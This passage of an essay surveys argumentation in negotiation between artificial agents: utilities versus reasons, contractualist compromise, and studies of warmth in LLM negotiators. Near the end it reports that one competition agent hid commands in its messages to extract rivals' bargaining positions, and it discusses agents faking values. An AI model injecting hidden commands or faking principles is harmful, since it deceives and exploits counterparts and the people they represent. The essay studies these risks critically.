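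1. N wants to hang a picture. It has a hammer but no nail, so it asks M for M's nail.
2. M refuses because it needs the nail to hang a mirror.
3. N points out that M has a screwdriver and offers M a screw, so that M will no longer need the nail.
4. M can now give up its goal of keeping the nail, and the two can swap.

Before M agrees, it has to believe that N has a screw and will hand it over, and that the screw will hold the mirror. Suppose a hung mirror is worth 10 to M, and M is sure that the nail would hold but only 90 percent sure about the screw. The swap is then worth 9 and keeping the nail is worth 10, so a self-interested M should refuse. Even if M were certain about the screw, it would gain nothing by swapping, unless it had no hammer and so couldn't use the nail. In Prakken's outline, M accepts any proposal to which it finds no counterargument, so it is helpful by default because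 its designer gave it that rule.

M wanted the nail only to hang the mirror, and it still wants to hang the mirror. Expected utility theory can therefore describe the exchange as M learning something about screws. This resembles deferring to another's judgement in the off-switch game, except that M can check N's reasoning instead of relying on N's record.

Kraus and colleagues also count threats and promises as arguments. In their example, one robot on Mars asks another to dig for a mineral, and the second refuses. The first can threaten to break the second's antenna, or promise to help it move equipment the next day. If digging would lower the second robot's utility by 4 and losing the antenna would lower it by 20, the second robot should give in when it thinks the first is more than 20 percent likely to carry out the threat. A threat changes the consequences of refusing without changing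 what the second robot wants. Because agents may lie, Kraus and colleagues have each agent evaluate a message before changing its beliefs.

In the standards game, both firms know all the payoffs, but they can still gain by explaining their preferences. Suppose Row prefers A only because its engineers already know how to use it. If Row says so, Column can offer to retrain them, which it would not have thought of from the payoff table alone and which might make B as good for Row as A.

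Van Veenen and Prakken argue in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* that giving reasons for a refusal can make negotiation more efficient, and that letting the other side dispute those reasons can expose bad ones. Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009) ran experiments with artificial agents and found that arguing helped more when resources were scarce. Agents with imperfect knowledge also did better if they could argue, and arguing early in a negotiation was more efficient than arguing late.

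### When it is safe to give a reason

Giving a reason can also weaken a negotiator's position. A buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch will hide the deadline, because a seller who knew could hold out for more money. If the seller also wants a quick sale but hides this to avoid seeming eager, neither learns that the other wants one too.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a way around this problem. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. In one group, after a pair reached a deal, a language model interviewed each person in private and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it. Both people accepted 87 percent of the time. People in this group rated their satisfaction with their final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those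 in the control group. The proposals added terms that people's own agreements almost never contained, and they rarely changed the price.

Yang and Nyarko explain that a buyer no longer gains from hiding a deadline once the price is fixed, because the seller can't reopen the deal without the buyer's consent. They cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer wanted most, and that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers. Suppliers recommended it 94 percent of the time after winning the auction, but only 42 percent of the time when asked before the auction.

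Earlier systems also proposed improvements after a deal, but they based them on utilities people had stated before negotiating. In one large study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Users of a similar system reported that their preferences had changed during the talks, which made the suggestions unattractive. This supports Kersten and Noronha's point that some of what matters to negotiators emerges only as they negotiate.

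The new experiment made it unusually easy to be open, because the instructions told participants that they were not competing with each other for a bonus. It also tested only one use of reasons, in which participants gave them to a go-between to help it find better deals. Neither side had to persuade the other.

### Committing to values

Edelman and colleagues object more generally to utilities because a preference ordering leaves out the reasons for the preferences. It can record that someone ranks honesty highly, but not that they do so because honesty makes trust possible. If one community ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, each may have arguments that the other could answer or come to accept. The two orderings omit these arguments, which makes the disagreement look like a difference in taste.

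Edelman and colleagues also argue that utilities turn shared norms into private payoffs. People may bow in greeting because this is how their community shows respect. To explain this, a utility model must add a private reward for bowing or assume some later benefit. Edelman and colleagues accept that such models can "technically model" social behaviour, but think the models miss its meaning. They add that individual maximisation cannot always describe people who act as members of a group (team reasoners) or who ask what would happen if everyone did the same, although it can often describe team reasoners.

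Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative they call thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. They don't think written principles are enough either. For example, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't specify whether a machine should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

One existing method represents values as the things people pay attention to when they make a choice. In interviews, a language model asked people how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some began with a verdict, for example that she shouldn't have one because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Someone with the opposite verdict could share that concern, so the two might agree on what advice to give.

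Edelman and colleagues propose that artificial negotiators make commitments about their values instead of revealing their utility functions or source code. Because a value applies to many situations, such a commitment could cover cases neither side had foreseen. Each side could also look for deals that serve both sides' values. The negotiators would also ask whether each party, and the institutions that enforce the agreement, could accept the justification for it. This is a form of contractualist reasoning, which judges principles by whether people could justify them to one another.

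An agent can reason this way even when it can't talk to the others. In virtual bargaining, it works out what everyone would agree to if they could negotiate, and then does its part. In the dilemma game, both agents would agree to cooperate, so two virtual bargainers cooperate in a single round. But like a Kantian, a virtual bargainer has to recognise ordinary maximisers to avoid exploitation. In the standards game, the firms would agree to toss a coin, but if each firm only imagines the toss, they may imagine different results. They need a random event that both can see, or a convention about whose standard to use.

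Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. One open question they list is how to formalise commitments to values in a way that guarantees cooperation.

### What people consider a good compromise

Researchers have begun to test one part of the contractualist idea. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked whether people judge compromises by adding up everyone's benefits or by multiplying them, as Nash's solution does. The paper treats the sum as the utilitarian rule and the product as a contractualist one.

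American participants imagined that a health department was choosing between three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. For example, one proposal might save two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another might save each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 compared with 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 compared with 10,201). Participants chose the "best compromise", some of them with the help of charts that showed the proposal with the largest sum covering the largest area, or the one with the largest product filling the largest volume.

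The table gives the results for cases where the two rules disagreed, with 216 responses in each row.

| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

The product was the most popular choice in every condition, even when people saw only the chart that favoured the sum. People also preferred it to a rule that helps the worst-off group most. When Moore and colleagues compared it with a sum that penalised inequality, people preferred the product wherever the two disagreed, whatever the size of the penalty.

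One explanation for these answers is that a product becomes small if any group gets almost nothing, and such a group would have good grounds to object. The usual objection to sums, that utilities have no common unit, can't explain the answers, since everyone's benefits were in the same units, such as dollars or days. But the word "compromise" may have suggested that nobody should be left out. The participants were also judging as outsiders, so we can't infer from their answers what they would have accepted as members of the group that got $1.

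Moore and colleagues gave the same choices to several language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4, a model from 2023, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But it was erratic on easier questions. In cases like the one above, except that both rules led to the same proposal, most people who saw a chart chose that proposal, while GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. GPT-4 did better when the benefits could be any number from 1 to 101. Smaller models were closer to chance throughout.

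### Does warmth pay?

Language models can now negotiate in ordinary language, so researchers can test whether being considerate helps a negotiator. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition at MIT in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained with each other 180,098 times over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of furniture. Another model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness).

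Warm agents earned less per deal than cold agents but did better overall because they reached more deals. For example, a warm agent that gets 50 from each deal and reaches one 80 percent of the time would average 40, while a cold agent that gets 60 but reaches one only 60 percent of the time would average 36. Dominant agents got better terms but had longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal. When price was the only issue, they claimed more on average, even counting the failures.

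Agents also rated their dealings with warm counterparts more highly. But the competition doesn't prove that warmth caused any of these results. The participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. The agent with the best combined results relied mainly on thorough preparation, working out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer.

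In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let versions of the company's AI model, Claude, buy and sell personal belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Some employees had asked for friendly tactics and others for aggressive ones. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

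The choice of model had a larger effect. In some versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave people a stronger or a weaker model without telling them which. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model they had. If most negotiators can't tell when they have done badly, we can't use their satisfaction to judge whether a concession was worth making.

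In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents with an agreeable personality eventually conceded more than 40 percent in a negotiation over a refund, while disagreeable ones mostly conceded less than 10 percent. Refusing to concede can also prevent a deal. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that disagreeable agents based on GPT-4o revised their opening offer in 90 percent of negotiations but accepted a deal in only 1 percent.

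*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) tested a game with several parties. An environmental group scored lower when it was willing to compromise, while a greedy agent kept a higher score. When every party was greedy, results got worse. These incentives are like those in the dilemma game.

Warmth can also be used to exploit someone. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that warm signals from the other side led them to concede too much. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that in bargaining games with several players, programs that made aggressive proposals gained the most, even though others often rejected those proposals.

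Research on people is also mixed. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites one study in which warm communication led to worse results in negotiations over how to divide a fixed gain, and another in which showing positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and win concessions. In a third study, anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Curhan made a similar point about the MIT competition in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, saying that someone with no alternative may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold. Warmth therefore seems to help most when either side could walk away, which is also when both sides have a reason to compromise under Nash's theory.

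### Faked values and manipulation

Agents that gain by seeming principled have a reason to fake their principles, which Edelman and colleagues list as another open problem. A stated value is at least easier to check than a stated utility, because it has implications for other cases. If Row says it wants A because it believes in open standards, Column can check whether Row supported them when they reduced its sales. If Row says only that A is worth 3 to it, Column has nothing to check. But the results in *When Agents Lie* suggest that a good record may not predict what an agent will do in a new situation.

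An agent open to persuasion can also be manipulated. One agent in the MIT competition hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It claimed more value than any other agent, but the others gave it some of the lowest ratings.

Ordinary persuasion can be harder to judge. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people form many of their preferences while interacting with others and with technology. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers mean the same thing. Kanwal and Tran therefore want limits on how AI systems influence preferences. Among other things, changes should be based on good information, and people should still endorse them after reflection.

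N's argument about the screw meets both conditions, because M can check the facts and would still accept the argument if it knew everything N knew. A friendly tone that leads an agent to accept a worse price probably doesn't. Many cases are less clear. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people what they want can change what they want. The interviewer in Yang and Nyarko's experiment asked people to describe their interests, then suggested terms they might like. Some of those who later accepted the new deal may have wanted the extra terms only because the interviewer had mentioned them.

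An agent could protect itself by ignoring all arguments, but M would then lose any deal that depended on the screw. The agent could instead accept only arguments it can verify, but few arguments about values can be verified the way a claim about screws can.

### Would a richer utility function do as well?

A defender of expected utility could reply that this requires no new theory. M's change of mind follows from a fixed utility for hanging the mirror and a new belief about screws. If an agent cares about how it justifies a deal, we can treat the same deal under two justifications as two outcomes with separate utilities. As in Sen's dispute over whether utility merely records choice, this works only if the modeler already knows which outcomes to distinguish and what utilities to assign them.

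Edelman and colleagues reply that representing justifications this way would take an impractically large number of outcomes. If each of ten reasons might or might not apply to a deal, that deal becomes 1,024 outcomes. The four outcomes of the standards game would become 4,096, and someone would have to assign each firm a utility for every one. A list of the ten reasons and how they bear on each choice would be much shorter.

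Reasons are also more useful than utilities for finding new options. A utility function can only rank deals that someone has already thought of. When Row explains that it wants A because its engineers know how to use it, Column can think of retraining them. However, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models correctly worked out what their counterparts wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the result.

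A designer who replaces utilities with reasons still has to specify by hand which reasons count, how strong they are, and when a party may reasonably reject a justification. These decisions have much the same role as the weight on another agent's payoff, but they are harder to state precisely. Moore and colleagues chose a product of utilities when they wanted a contractualist rule they could test.

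Even good reasons may not settle a dispute. Suppose Row's engineers know A, Column's know B, and retraining either group would cost the same. Each firm can accept that the other's reason is as good as its own, but they still need some other way to choose, such as a coin toss.
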